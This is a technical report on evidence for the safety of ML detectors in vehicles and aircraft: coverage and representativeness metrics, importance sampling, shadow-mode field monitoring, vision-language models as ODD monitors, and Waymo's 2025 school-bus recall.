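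The coverage figures for whole test sets are less convincing. The share of test pairs missing from the training data stayed between 5% and 10% at all angles, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Only the reverse measure, the share of *training* pairs missing from the test data, rose steadily as accuracy fell. This measure reflects conditions the network was trained on but not tested on, which would not worry a safety engineer.

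A follow-up paper, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023), compared the combinations found among correctly and wrongly classified test examples in six small datasets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer. The two groups differed in nearly every case, but the size of the difference depended strongly on the dataset. Transforming the data first to move different classes further apart increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons and reduced it in three.

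Unequal group sizes could explain part of this more simply. The wine data have only about 36 test examples per run. If a classifier is right on 85% of them, the correct group has about 30 examples and the wrong group about five, and five examples will contain fewer combinations than 30 examples do. The comparison does not appear to correct for this. Cody and Freeman also found larger differences for more accurate classifiers, which is what unequal group sizes alone would produce.

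Coverage measures based on the network's internals have performed worse. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied 100 networks with 25 metrics and concluded that improving coverage does not help make a network more robust. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared test sets with different coverage and found that those with higher coverage rarely revealed significantly more faults.

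Coverage has been more useful for generating difficult tests. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) drew new test cases from thinly covered parts of a model's feature space. On these cases, some networks with high benchmark scores lost more than 70% of their accuracy. Dola and colleagues generated test images by combining values of an image generator's hidden variables. These images were more varied and exposed rare faults more effectively than those from existing methods. Both results support using coverage to decide where to look for failures, but they do not establish that a detector will do well in service if its test data cover the domain.

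### Stop signs and railway tracks

Two case studies apply several coverage measures to the test data of safety-related systems. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, start with a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.3% of the stop signs in a German collection of traffic-sign photographs. The list of conditions showed that the collection had no images with snow. This gap pointed to a serious weakness, because the network missed 32.6% of the signs once Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to the images.

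The network missed 98.3% of the stop signs in images altered until every missing pair of neuron activations had occurred. This figure is hard to relate to performance on any road, because the alterations targeted patterns inside the network rather than conditions a driver might meet.

Sahu and Carlan's other system marks the pixels that belong to railway tracks and other parts of a scene. Its 1,000 test images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%. The system's mean IoU over the classes, which measures how accurately it marked areas, was 57.7%. But the weather labels included only sun, rain and cloud, so the coverage figure did not account for fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the same images, the mean IoU fell to 43.9%.

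The comparison shows that a detector can have a large, untested weakness in an ordinary condition even with nearly perfect pair coverage. It does not show that training on fog would have prevented the loss, since fog hides part of the scene from any camera. Artificial fog may also be harder or easier than real fog.

### Whether better-covered training data make a better model

Few experiments vary the coverage of the *training* data. Cody and colleagues trained one network on 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees and another on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, then tested both at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The broader training set left 232 of the 30,000 test images uncovered, compared with 1,337 for the narrower set. Overall accuracy was about 85% for the second network and 73% for the first. However, the second network had a third more training images and had trained on one of the three test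 angles, so the experiment doesn't show that coverage alone caused the gain.

They also tried using coverage to choose which new images to label. Further training the upright-digit network on only uncovered images did not improve it. Mixing these images into a random sample gave a worse result than the random sample alone. Sampling more widely from the regions of the map where uncovered images occurred did help. A team that fills each empty cell with one or two odd examples may therefore see no improvement, or even slightly worse performance.

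*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a more direct test of neuron coverage. The researchers retrained a network with added examples that activated additional units, and compared it with one retrained on examples that left coverage unchanged. The examples that raised coverage were no more effective.

The experiment closest to pedestrian detection had the same outcome. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) trained a YOLO detector on 10,000 images of crowds. They altered other images by changing the brightness, blurring, cropping or adding adversarial noise, and added those on which the detector did much worse to the training data. Average precision on altered images rose by 26% to 64% (relative), depending on the type of alteration. When they kept only altered images that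 also raised neuron coverage, they found no evidence of further benefit.

On this evidence, neuron coverage does little to show that a dataset is adequate. Counts of named conditions are more useful, because an empty cell identifies a condition that a team can go out and film. The value of a filled cell depends on the data in it.

### A full cell with one unusual image

The cell for wheelchair users in fog on unlit streets might contain only one image, of a person wearing a reflective jacket. If the image is in the training data, the detector may learn to respond to the jacket. If it is in the test data, the detector may find the person easily and score 100% in that cell. The coverage figure would be the same if the cell held 50 wheelchair users in ordinary clothes.

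Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that a single example can satisfy their measure and suggest checking the number of examples in each cell. A minimum count helps only if the examples differ. If the team filmed 20 volunteers on a test track where safety rules require reflective jackets, the cell would still be misleading because it would include nobody without one.

Survey researchers know this problem from *quota sampling*, in which interviewers must find, say, 50 women over 60 but may choose which ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that most image collections work the same way. Quotas give reliable estimates only under several conditions, including near-random selection within each group. The paper cites a classic study of Italian towns, by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, in which a purposely chosen sample gave poor results for uncontrolled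 characteristics. Clothing is an uncontrolled characteristic in the wheelchair cell.

Goldman and Tsotsos's conclusion that test sets have little statistical foundation for evaluating models is too strong for cases where random selection is possible. They describe one such case, in which a hospital can test on every X-ray it takes in a year, as long as its X-rays do not change much from year to year. Their objection also applies mainly to test data, which have to support an estimate. Training data need not be a random sample, so a team may deliberately include many unusual wheelchair users to teach the detector more than one kind. For the test cell, the team should use whichever wheelchair users its cars happen to meet in fog, even though collecting enough of them will be slow.

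### An attribute that nobody listed

In the digits experiment, only rotation changed between training and testing, and it was not among the four attributes. Three of them hardly depend on rotation. Coverage tracked accuracy only because the fourth, the map of similar-looking images, does depend on it, and the correlation disappeared when Cody and colleagues left the map out. They could add an attribute that reflected rotation because they knew rotation was the problem. A team preparing a detector for the road does not know in advance which change will cause problems.

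A coverage figure can change a lot when someone extends the list. Suppose the town dataset covers all 238 admissible pairs, and an engineer then adds clothing as a seventh attribute with four values: ordinary, reflective, dark from head to foot, and costume. This creates 96 new pairs. If everyone in the data wears ordinary clothes, only 24 of the new pairs are occupied, and pair coverage drops from 100% to 262 ÷ 334, or 78%, although the images have not changed. If the data already include all four kinds of clothing in varied conditions, coverage may hardly drop at all. Gladisch and colleagues saw both effects when they added road friction to a description of roads and lanes. They needed 63 more test cases when friction was fixed at "normal" in the 420 existing ones, but usually none when they assigned it at random.

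*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes a distinction by de Gelder and colleagues that partly addresses the problem. They compute the usual measure, which is the share of the domain that the recorded data cover, and also the share of the recorded data that the description covers. If 3% of the people in a team's recordings are on electric scooters and fit none of the four pedestrian types, the second figure is 97%, and the team has a reason to extend the list. A woman under a large umbrella does not lower this figure because, like a firefighter, she counts as an "adult on foot".

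Every measure in this section can reach 100% even if the description omits umbrellas and the recordings contain none, as could easily happen when a team records only in a dry summer.

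## Representativeness of the data

A test set can contain every class and still give a misleading average if the proportions are wrong, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs. *Representativeness* is how closely the mix of conditions in the data matches a *target distribution*, the share that each condition should have.

EASA's concept paper uses "representative" to describe data that mirror a population. EASA expects developers to verify that they sampled the data independently and according to the right distribution. Many researchers instead use the word for data that cover a population's variety. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish these two senses in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*. Of 108 papers that introduced datasets in one track of NeurIPS 2021, 61% described their data in terms of coverage and 14% as a miniature of the population.

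Representativeness also differs from completeness and balance. Suppose the first row below is the target for a town, and a team picks 100 pedestrians in three different ways:

| | Adult, day | Adult, night | Child, day | Child, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80% | 15.6% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Representative only | 80 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Complete only | 40 | 57 | 2 | 1 |
| Balanced only | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

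The representative set matches the target as closely as a set of 100 people can, but it has no children at night and 24 adults for every child. The complete set has all four combinations, but it has too many adults at night and only three children. The balanced set has equal numbers of children and adults, and equal numbers of people at night and by day, but it lacks two of the four combinations.

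### Where the target comes from

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, rank the sources developers can use to define a parameter. The first choice is representative real-world records, followed by reference simulations, then a physical argument, and finally expert judgement or an industry standard. If none of these is available, developers mark the parameter as undefined and investigate further.

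For the town detector, a weather archive could supply the share of wet hours, and the town's latitude determines the hours of darkness. An expert might have to guess how often a parked van hides part of a pedestrian.

Different records can give very different targets. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) found a crash rate about ten times higher in data from instrumented cars than in records of non-fatal crashes, and warns that such sources estimate different things. In the Swedish figures that SMIRK's developers used, people under 20 make up 23% of the population but 12% of those in fatal accidents. To work out how often its detector misses the people it meets, a team needs the share of encounters with cars that involve people under 20, which neither percentage measures.

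*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate representativeness if the population's distribution is unknown. Developers can still estimate the distribution and state how uncertain they are. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* combines an expert's opinion with observations:

estimated share = (s × expert's share + observed count) ÷ (s + number of observations)

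Here s is the number of observations that would carry as much weight as the expert's opinion. Suppose the expert estimates that 5% of encounters occur on wet nights, and the team observes 12 in 100. If s is between 5 and 20, the combined estimate is between 10.8% and 11.7%. This range reflects only the uncertainty about s. With 100 observations, sampling error alone makes a true share from about 7% to 20% plausible.

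The paper's worked example also shows how a target can become circular. A target estimated from the dataset under test will nearly always match that dataset well. The example compares 1,600 invented test scenarios with an estimated target and reports that under 0.5% of the mix would have to change for the two to match. But the mismatch grows with s just as it would if the same 1,600 scenarios had served as the observations of the road. The scenarios differ by roughly 10% from the expert's frequencies when the two are compared directly. The paper leaves the dependence between the two distributions to future work.

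### Three measures of mismatch

Divide a parameter into k bins. Let pᵢ be the target share of bin i, qᵢ its share in the data and n the number of examples. The *chi-squared* statistic is

χ² = n × [(q₁ − p₁)²/p₁ + … + (q_k − p_k)²/p_k]

If the data are independent draws from the target, χ² is usually close to k − 1. Testers reject the match if χ² exceeds a limit that chance would exceed only 5% of the time. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is

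D = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + p_k ln(p_k/q_k)

It is zero for a perfect match and grows fastest where the target expects examples and the data have few. *Cramér's V*, in the form used for this comparison, removes the effect of n from chi-squared:

V = √(χ²/n)

Take 200 pedestrians and a target of 70% by day, 10% at dusk and 20% at night:

| | Expected | Found | Contribution to χ² | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
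| Day | 140 | 156 | 1.83 | −0.076 |
| Dusk | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Night | 40 | 24 | 6.40 | 0.102 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 8.23 | 0.026 |

V is √(8.23/200), or 0.20. The χ² of 8.23 exceeds the limit of 5.99 for three bins, so the test rejects the match. With 50 pedestrians in the same proportions (39, 5 and 6), D and V stay the same, but χ² falls to 2.06 and the data pass.

Because χ² is proportional to n, a large enough dataset fails the test however small the mismatch. Suppose a team has 1.97 million examples, with 70.1% taken by day, 10% at dusk and 19.9% at night. Each share is within a tenth of a percentage point of its target, but χ² is 12.7 and the test rejects the match. The rejection is correct, since chance is unlikely to explain even this difference, but the difference has no practical importance. Assumed targets are never exactly right, so almost any very large dataset will fail.

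Frames or rows recorded moments apart make this worse, because the test counts each one as an independent example.

### The EASA and Collins Aerospace trial

EASA tried such tests with the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace in a project mainly about formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software. The example was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings for ground maintenance (EASA, *IPC Project ForMuLA*). *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists statistical checks of data quality as part of the demonstration.

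Stefani, Christensen and colleagues describe how the project compared the time aircraft spent in each phase of flight with normal (bell-shaped) target distributions from the operational design domain. The project used four goodness-of-fit tests, with chi-squared as the main example. The result was a pass or a fail, and the project team found that data could fail even when they visibly matched the target. A different significance level could change the result, but the team would then have to justify that level. The dataset was also small, and bins with few or no expected examples made the test less reliable.

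### The German Aerospace Center's second study

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues had the opposite problem, with 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations of each of the two collision-avoidance systems, vertical and horizontal. They first used a chi-squared test to compare the time to closest approach with its target, an even spread. The values were almost evenly spread, but the test rejected the match at every number of bins they tried, so they used the divergence and Cramér's V instead.

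The table shows six of their eight parameters. The last column is a recalculation explained below.

| Parameter | Assumed target | Bins filled | Divergence | V as published | V recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 | 1.67 |
| Own climb or descent rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 | 2.35 |
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.013 |
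| Distance to the other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 | 0.21 |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 | 2.77 |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 | 5.54 |

Relative altitude spanned 92.96% of its permitted range and filled nearly 90% of its bins. Its V was rated "Good", but its divergence was rated "Fail" because most of the altitudes lay within 500 feet of zero, whereas the assumed target distribution spread them over 2,800 feet in either direction.

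The researchers attribute the disagreement to the treatment of empty bins. The divergence is infinite if a bin has a target share but no data, so they give each empty bin a share of one in a million. An empty bin with a target share of 1% then adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001), or 0.09, to the divergence. If they used one in a billion instead, it would add 0.16. The same bin adds only its target share, 0.01, to V².

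This difference is real, but it cannot explain the published figures. The study uses the formula for V given above, but its discussion section mentions a further division by the degrees of freedom. With 100 bins, this division makes V smaller by a factor of √99, or about 10. The published values fit the formula with the division. Without it, a V of 0.0013 for time to closest approach would mean a χ² of about 3 at most, far below the limit of 123, and the chi-squared test would not have rejected that parameter.

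Undoing the division raises the V for altitude from 0.1682 to about 1.67, which is a clear "Fail". The two measures then agree on every parameter with empty bins, and the rating for distance to the other aircraft drops from "Excellent" to "Moderate". The disagreement about altitude therefore probably comes from a scaling error.

The ratings also rest on limits that the researchers call engineering guidance, and EASA sets no numerical limits for either measure. The study rates a divergence below 0.05 as "Excellent" and one of 0.5 or more as "Fail". For V, the corresponding limits are 0.1 and 0.4. The two scales don't match, since the 200 pedestrians in the worked example score "Excellent" on divergence but "Moderate" on V.

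The researchers also assumed the targets, using expert knowledge and engineering judgement. They accept that the broad target for altitude partly caused its "Fail", because realistic encounters cluster at small differences in altitude. The "Excellent" for time to closest approach needs the same caution, because the time counts down steadily as two aircraft approach, so recording it at regular intervals produces an even spread regardless of the traffic.

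Altitude fails the study's rule because at least one of its bins is empty. The rule requires every bin to contain at least one example before the divergence and V are considered.

### What single parameters miss

The study checks each parameter separately and leaves combinations to a separate test of completeness. A dataset can pass both checks and still have far too few examples of an important combination. Suppose 20% of a town's pedestrians should appear at night and 25% in the wet:

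| 1,000 pedestrians | Dry day | Wet day | Dry night | Wet night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 600 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Data | 555 | 245 | 195 | 5 |

The data contain 200 people at night and 250 in the wet, so both parameters match their targets exactly. All four combinations occur, so pair coverage is 100%. But people on wet nights, when headlamps glare off the road, appear only a tenth as often as they should. Comparing all four combinations gives a V of 0.26, rated "Moderate", and a divergence of 0.08, still rated "Good".

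Comparing the shares of full combinations of attributes soon becomes impractical, because most combinations have too few examples for a reliable estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement* reduces the work by specifying only the dependencies that matter. In its example, five two-valued attributes form 32 combinations. Weather and speed depend on the type of road, and traffic depends on the time of day, so eight probabilities determine all 32 shares. If the developers don't know the dependencies, the paper recommends testing how much the result changes under different assumptions.

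EASA's concept paper warns that parameters such as time of day or brightness may be "too shallow" for images, since nobody can list every possible background. One alternative it describes is a *discriminator*, a function that estimates how likely a dataset is to come from the intended distribution. Developers check that it gives high values for data from the domain and low values for other data. The discriminator needs trustworthy examples of both kinds, but no labels. Cofer would initially limit the most safety-critical uses in aircraft to networks with a few simple sensor inputs, which excludes cameras.

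### Real frequencies against rare dangers

A representative test set contains very few of the cases that matter most. Children at night make up 0.4% of the first target in this section. A team would have to record about 10,500 pedestrians to collect the 42 children at night needed to support SMIRK's 7% limit. If the team films extra children at night instead, the test set no longer matches the target.

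*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the same conflict in road tests of automated cars. Tests must present conditions at their real frequencies for the results to reflect real use, but estimating rare events efficiently requires including them more often than they really occur. The paper found no published work that calculates how much a deliberately harder test programme would reduce the amount of driving needed.

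A team can resolve much of the conflict by collecting extra rare cases and correcting for them afterwards. It multiplies each result by a weight:

weight = target share of the condition ÷ its share in the test set

The average of the weighted results then estimates performance at the target frequencies. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) used it to estimate crash rates from simulations that over-represented dangerous situations.

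Suppose wet nights should account for 5% of pedestrians, but a team tests 500 people on wet nights and 500 in other conditions. The detector misses 150 of the first group (30%) and 10 of the second (2%). The raw miss rate is 16%. The weights are 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 for wet nights and 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9 for the rest, so the corrected rate is

(150 × 0.1 + 10 × 1.9) ÷ 1,000 = 3.4%

The team can report both the 30% for wet nights and the 3.4% overall from one test set. The cost is in the variance of the overall figure. Each miss in ordinary conditions now counts almost twice, so chance has a larger effect there. The table shows approximate 95% margins for different mixes of 1,000 independent pedestrians, with the same true miss rates:

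| Wet nights in the test set | Margin for the wet-night miss rate | Margin for the overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 points | ±1.1 points |
| 150 | ±7.3 points | ±1.0 points |
| 500 | ±4.0 points | ±1.2 points |
| 950 | ±2.9 points | ±3.7 points |

Increasing the number of wet-night cases from the natural 50 to 150 makes the overall estimate slightly more precise here, because wet-night results vary the most. With 950 wet-night cases, the few remaining ordinary cases carry a weight of 19 each, and the margin of error on the overall miss rate is larger than the miss rate itself.

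The best mix depends on where the detector fails, which the team doesn't know beforehand. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) therefore chooses driving scenarios by combining how challenging they are with how often they occur. However, *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) warns that importance sampling estimates may be inaccurate when the number of tests is strictly limited.

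Weighting the results cannot make up for missing data. If the team never films in fog, it has no fog results to weight. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states formally that every case that can occur and lead to an accident must have some chance of entering the test.

The accuracy of the corrected figure also depends on the accuracy of the target. If wet nights actually account for 10% of pedestrians, the overall miss rate is 4.8% instead of 3.4%. The team can recalculate this in a minute without repeating the test, provided it recorded the conditions for each image. Reweighting can't correct for an unrecorded difference within a condition, such as reflective jackets on all 500 people filmed on wet nights, because each of them gets the same weight of 0.1.

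## What observation in the field adds

A team has to observe what happens on the road to find out whether its description of the domain is right, because comparing the description with its data cannot show this. The team may find a condition that nobody listed, or learn that wet nights account for 10% of pedestrians when it had assumed 5%. It may also find that something has changed since it wrote the description, for example that a city has licensed hire scooters, a bus operator has fitted new lights, or the developers have released software that reacts differently to the same street.

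### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with vehicles that cause harm although every part works as designed, for instance because a detector cannot recognise people in heavy rain. It sorts scenarios according to whether the developers know of them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crossing by day, whom the detector finds reliably | A child on an unlit street, whom the detector often misses in tests |
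| Unknown | A firefighter, whom nobody listed but the detector finds anyway | A person in a costume, whom nobody listed and the detector misses |

(Strictly speaking, the bottom row can't have examples, because writing one down makes it known.)

Developers can reduce the known hazards by retraining the detector, redesigning the system or narrowing the ODD. They have to discover the unknown hazards before they can reduce them, unless a change made for another reason happens to help. Under the standard, developers should show that the remaining risk from both kinds of hazard is acceptably low. Nobody can list the unknown hazards, so the evidence about them has to be statistical, and much of it relies on two simple formulas.

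### What a clean record shows

Suppose a detector misses each pedestrian with probability p. The chance that it finds n pedestrians in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a record is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula used earlier for test cells. When n is large, this is very nearly

upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ n

because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. After 30,000 encounters without a miss, the team can say that the miss rate is below about one in 10,000. To show that it is below one in 10 million, the team needs 30 million encounters without a miss. If it has a single miss in that time, the limit becomes 4.7 ÷ n and it needs 47 million.

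The formula holds only if the encounters are independent. If the 30,000 encounters come from only 100 drives and the results within a drive have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 971 independent ones. The limit then rises from 0.01% to about 0.3%.

It also assumes that future encounters come from the same source as past ones. Suppose only 300 of the 30,000 encounters were in fog. A detector that misses 1% of people in fog and nobody else would still have a 5% chance of getting through all 30,000 without a miss. If the company then expands to a town where 20% of encounters are in fog, that detector will miss 0.2% of people overall, 20 times the limit the team calculated.

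The detector also has to stay the same. A new version starts with no record, however many miles the previous version was driven. The team may argue that the two versions are similar enough to share a record, but the formula does not support this.

Finally, the limit of 3 ÷ n assumes that the team notices every failure. If the team notices only a fraction d of them, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (n × d). If it notices one failure in five, the limit is five times as high.

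### The chance that the next observation is new

The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, addresses conditions that have not occurred yet:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all observations

The estimate can be understood by removing one observation from the collection and checking whether its kind still appears among the rest. It doesn't if that kind occurred only once. So if 12 kinds among 10,000 pedestrians occurred exactly once, 12 of the 10,000 possible removals would produce a "new" pedestrian, and the estimated probability that the next pedestrian is of a new kind is 0.12%, or about one in 830.

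The estimate is rough when only a few kinds occur exactly once. If five other kinds occurred exactly twice, the standard error would be about √(12 + 2 × 5) ÷ 10,000, or 0.05 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be from 0.03% to 0.21%.

Encountering a new kind of person is not necessarily dangerous, as SMIRK's road worker showed. But if each encounter had a 0.12% chance of involving a person of an unfamiliar kind, and a detector missed 30% of such people, it would miss about one person in 2,800 encounters, even if it never missed anyone of a familiar kind.

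Good-Turing also assumes that observations are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. Dependence can distort the estimate badly. If the team counts frames and each person appears in 30 of them, no kind occurs exactly once and the estimate is zero. Counting each person once avoids this, but observations can still be dependent, as when a carnival puts 40 people in costume into one afternoon's recordings. The source can also change. Last year's recordings could not reflect a scooter scheme that opened this spring.

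The result depends most on what counts as a kind. With the four pedestrian types in the town's ODD, a firefighter is an "adult on foot" and never counts as new. If the team records every detail of clothing and posture, nearly everyone counts as a new kind and the estimate approaches 100%. Wiesbrock's rule for splitting classes is a sensible guide for defining kinds.

### Running the detector silently

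Developers can collect observations without endangering anyone by running a new detector in *shadow mode*. The detector processes live camera images, but its output does not reach the brakes. A human or an older, approved system drives the car.

Storing and labelling everything would be far too expensive, so software on the car saves a short clip when something suggests that the detector made a mistake. For example, the driver may brake hard when the detector has reported nothing, or carry on at full speed when it has reported a pedestrian. Radar may track a moving object where the detector reports nothing, or a pedestrian may disappear from the detector's output for half a second and come back. A check for unfamiliar images, like the one in SMIRK, can also trigger a recording.

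People then label the clips. They may notice that several failures share a feature missing from the ODD, such as umbrellas, and add it to the ODD. The developers add some of the new clips to the training data and keep clips from other drives for testing. After retraining, they test the detector on the old slices as well as the new ones, because adding umbrella examples can worsen results elsewhere. The new version then runs silently as well.

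The saved clips are a good source of difficult training examples, but they are a poor basis for estimating a miss rate because the software chose them for signs of trouble. To estimate that rate, the team needs encounters chosen at random, or at least the probability that each clip was saved, so that it can weight the results.

Shadow mode can't show how other traffic would respond to the finished system. If the detector would have braked and the driver did not, the recording shows only what happened after the driver carried on, so the team has to simulate how the cars behind would have reacted to the braking.

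### The miss that nobody logs

Disagreement between the detector and another channel, such as the driver, reveals a detector's mistake only when the other channel gets it right. If the detector and the driver both miss a man in dark clothes, the software finds nothing unusual and the recording is overwritten. The same happens if the driver sees the man but doesn't need to brake because the man is waiting at the kerb.

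A log that relies on the driver's reaction to expose misses omits some of them and can also make the wrong slice look worse. Suppose a detector misses 200 pedestrians by day and 200 at night, and the driver's reaction exposes 60% of the daytime misses but only 20% of those at night. The log then contains 120 daytime misses and 40 at night. A team that set its priorities from the log would work on daytime detection, and if the next version missed more people at night, the log would barely change.

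If reviewers audit 3,000 randomly chosen encounters that no trigger flagged and find no miss, the rate of unlogged misses among such encounters is below about one in 1,000. Such a sample is hard to draw when the detector supplies the list of pedestrians, so the reviewers have to search randomly chosen stretches of video. They will also miss anyone who is invisible in the image, unless the test car carries another sensor, such as a thermal camera, whose failures have different causes.

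Records from outside the company, such as complaints, police reports and footage from other people's cameras, are another check because they do not depend on the detector. However, they cover only some places and some kinds of failure.

### Monitoring the domain while driving

A more immediate use of field observation is to detect when the car has left its ODD. A map can supply the road type and a sensor can measure rain, but detecting worn markings or a half-hidden sign requires a model that interprets images. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, could do this without special training.

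Researchers collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, based partly on ISO 34503, and measured how often a model named the right condition. GPT-4o did so for 40% of the images when given all 232 conditions in a plain list. Dividing the list among five specialised prompts, such as one for weather and one for signs, raised this to 59%, and adding definitions and step-by-step reasoning raised it to 73%. Making each answer depend on an earlier one tended to worsen the results. When the model had to classify the road first and then choose from the conditions that suited it, recall fell to 22%, because a mistake about the road led to mistakes in the conditions chosen.

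With the best prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73%, and two open models reached 67% and 45%. Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a car that relies on the model to notice when it should not be driving itself. They recommend the models for work in which people can correct mistakes, such as checking routes in advance. Even the best models may score below 73% on board, since most of the test images show daytime scenes and someone chose each one to show its condition clearly. All four models are old by the end of 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better.

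The main test could not measure false alarms, because each image had only one label. On a second dataset with fewer, more common road features, Gemini found 97.7% of them, but 29% of its reports were wrong. A car that acted on such reports would keep stopping or handing over control unnecessarily, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose a monitor that estimates expected performance and its uncertainty instead of giving a yes or no. For a car that parks itself, they trace the hazard of hitting a pedestrian back to measurable conditions such as fog, light and speed. A probability model makes the estimate by combining current readings with what is known about the detector and its data.

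They also use simulated drives to refine the limits of the domain, and the results show why someone should review such limits before a car uses them. One learned rule puts speeds above 43.8 km/h outside the domain, while another puts speeds above 56.6 km/h inside it when there is little rain. If fog is measured in metres of visibility, as in their table of limits, the rules put those higher speeds in heavier rain inside the domain when visibility is at most 2,615 metres, but outside it when visibility is better. These results seem to reflect accidents of the simulated data, much as an over-fitted detector picks up accidents of its training images.

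A monitor of this type checks only the conditions on its list, so it can detect that a night is too foggy but not that the street is full of people in costume. A check for unfamiliar images can sometimes detect conditions missing from the list, but it also rejects some ordinary people, as SMIRK's check rejected the road worker.

When field observation reveals a weakness that developers cannot fix quickly, they can narrow the ODD. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has done this twice in 2026. According to an NHTSA recall notice, Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and by 20 April it had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. According to another NHTSA notice, its cars might also enter closed construction zones on freeways, so Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. It did not narrow the ODD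 in response to a weakness involving school buses.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, near children who were getting off. A media report prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency noted that the system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week, and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

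NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a car waiting at a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo found the earliest event it knows of, from 22 September, through its own field monitoring. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause. Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

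All of the 100 million miles came before the release that produced the fault, so they were not evidence about it. However, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by Waymos since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

Outside records were particularly good in Austin, Texas, where the school district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024. The district wrote to Waymo in November that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place. Those five do not prove that the correction failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

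The later violations are harder to explain away. The district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That was five more in roughly five school weeks, excluding holidays. The old rate would have produced seven or eight on average in that time, and five or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance. The district's figures up to then therefore gave little sign that the correction had made a difference.

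In early December the district also lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session, and Waymo brought two cars. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes Waymo's description of the session as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

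A session with seven buses in one car park on one day can supply pictures of lights that the training data lack, but it is a weak test of whether a fault is gone. If the cars approached the buses 200 times without a mistake (an invented figure), the 3 ÷ n formula would put the failure rate below 1.5%. A car that failed on one approach in 1,000 would still complete all 200 without a mistake 82% of the time. The approaches would also not be independent, because they would share the same buses, place and day.

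The district also asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when school buses carry children. That would have narrowed the ODD, as Waymo later did for bad weather and freeways, but the transport director said the company disagreed. Waymo maintained that its cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo also said none of the incidents involved a collision.

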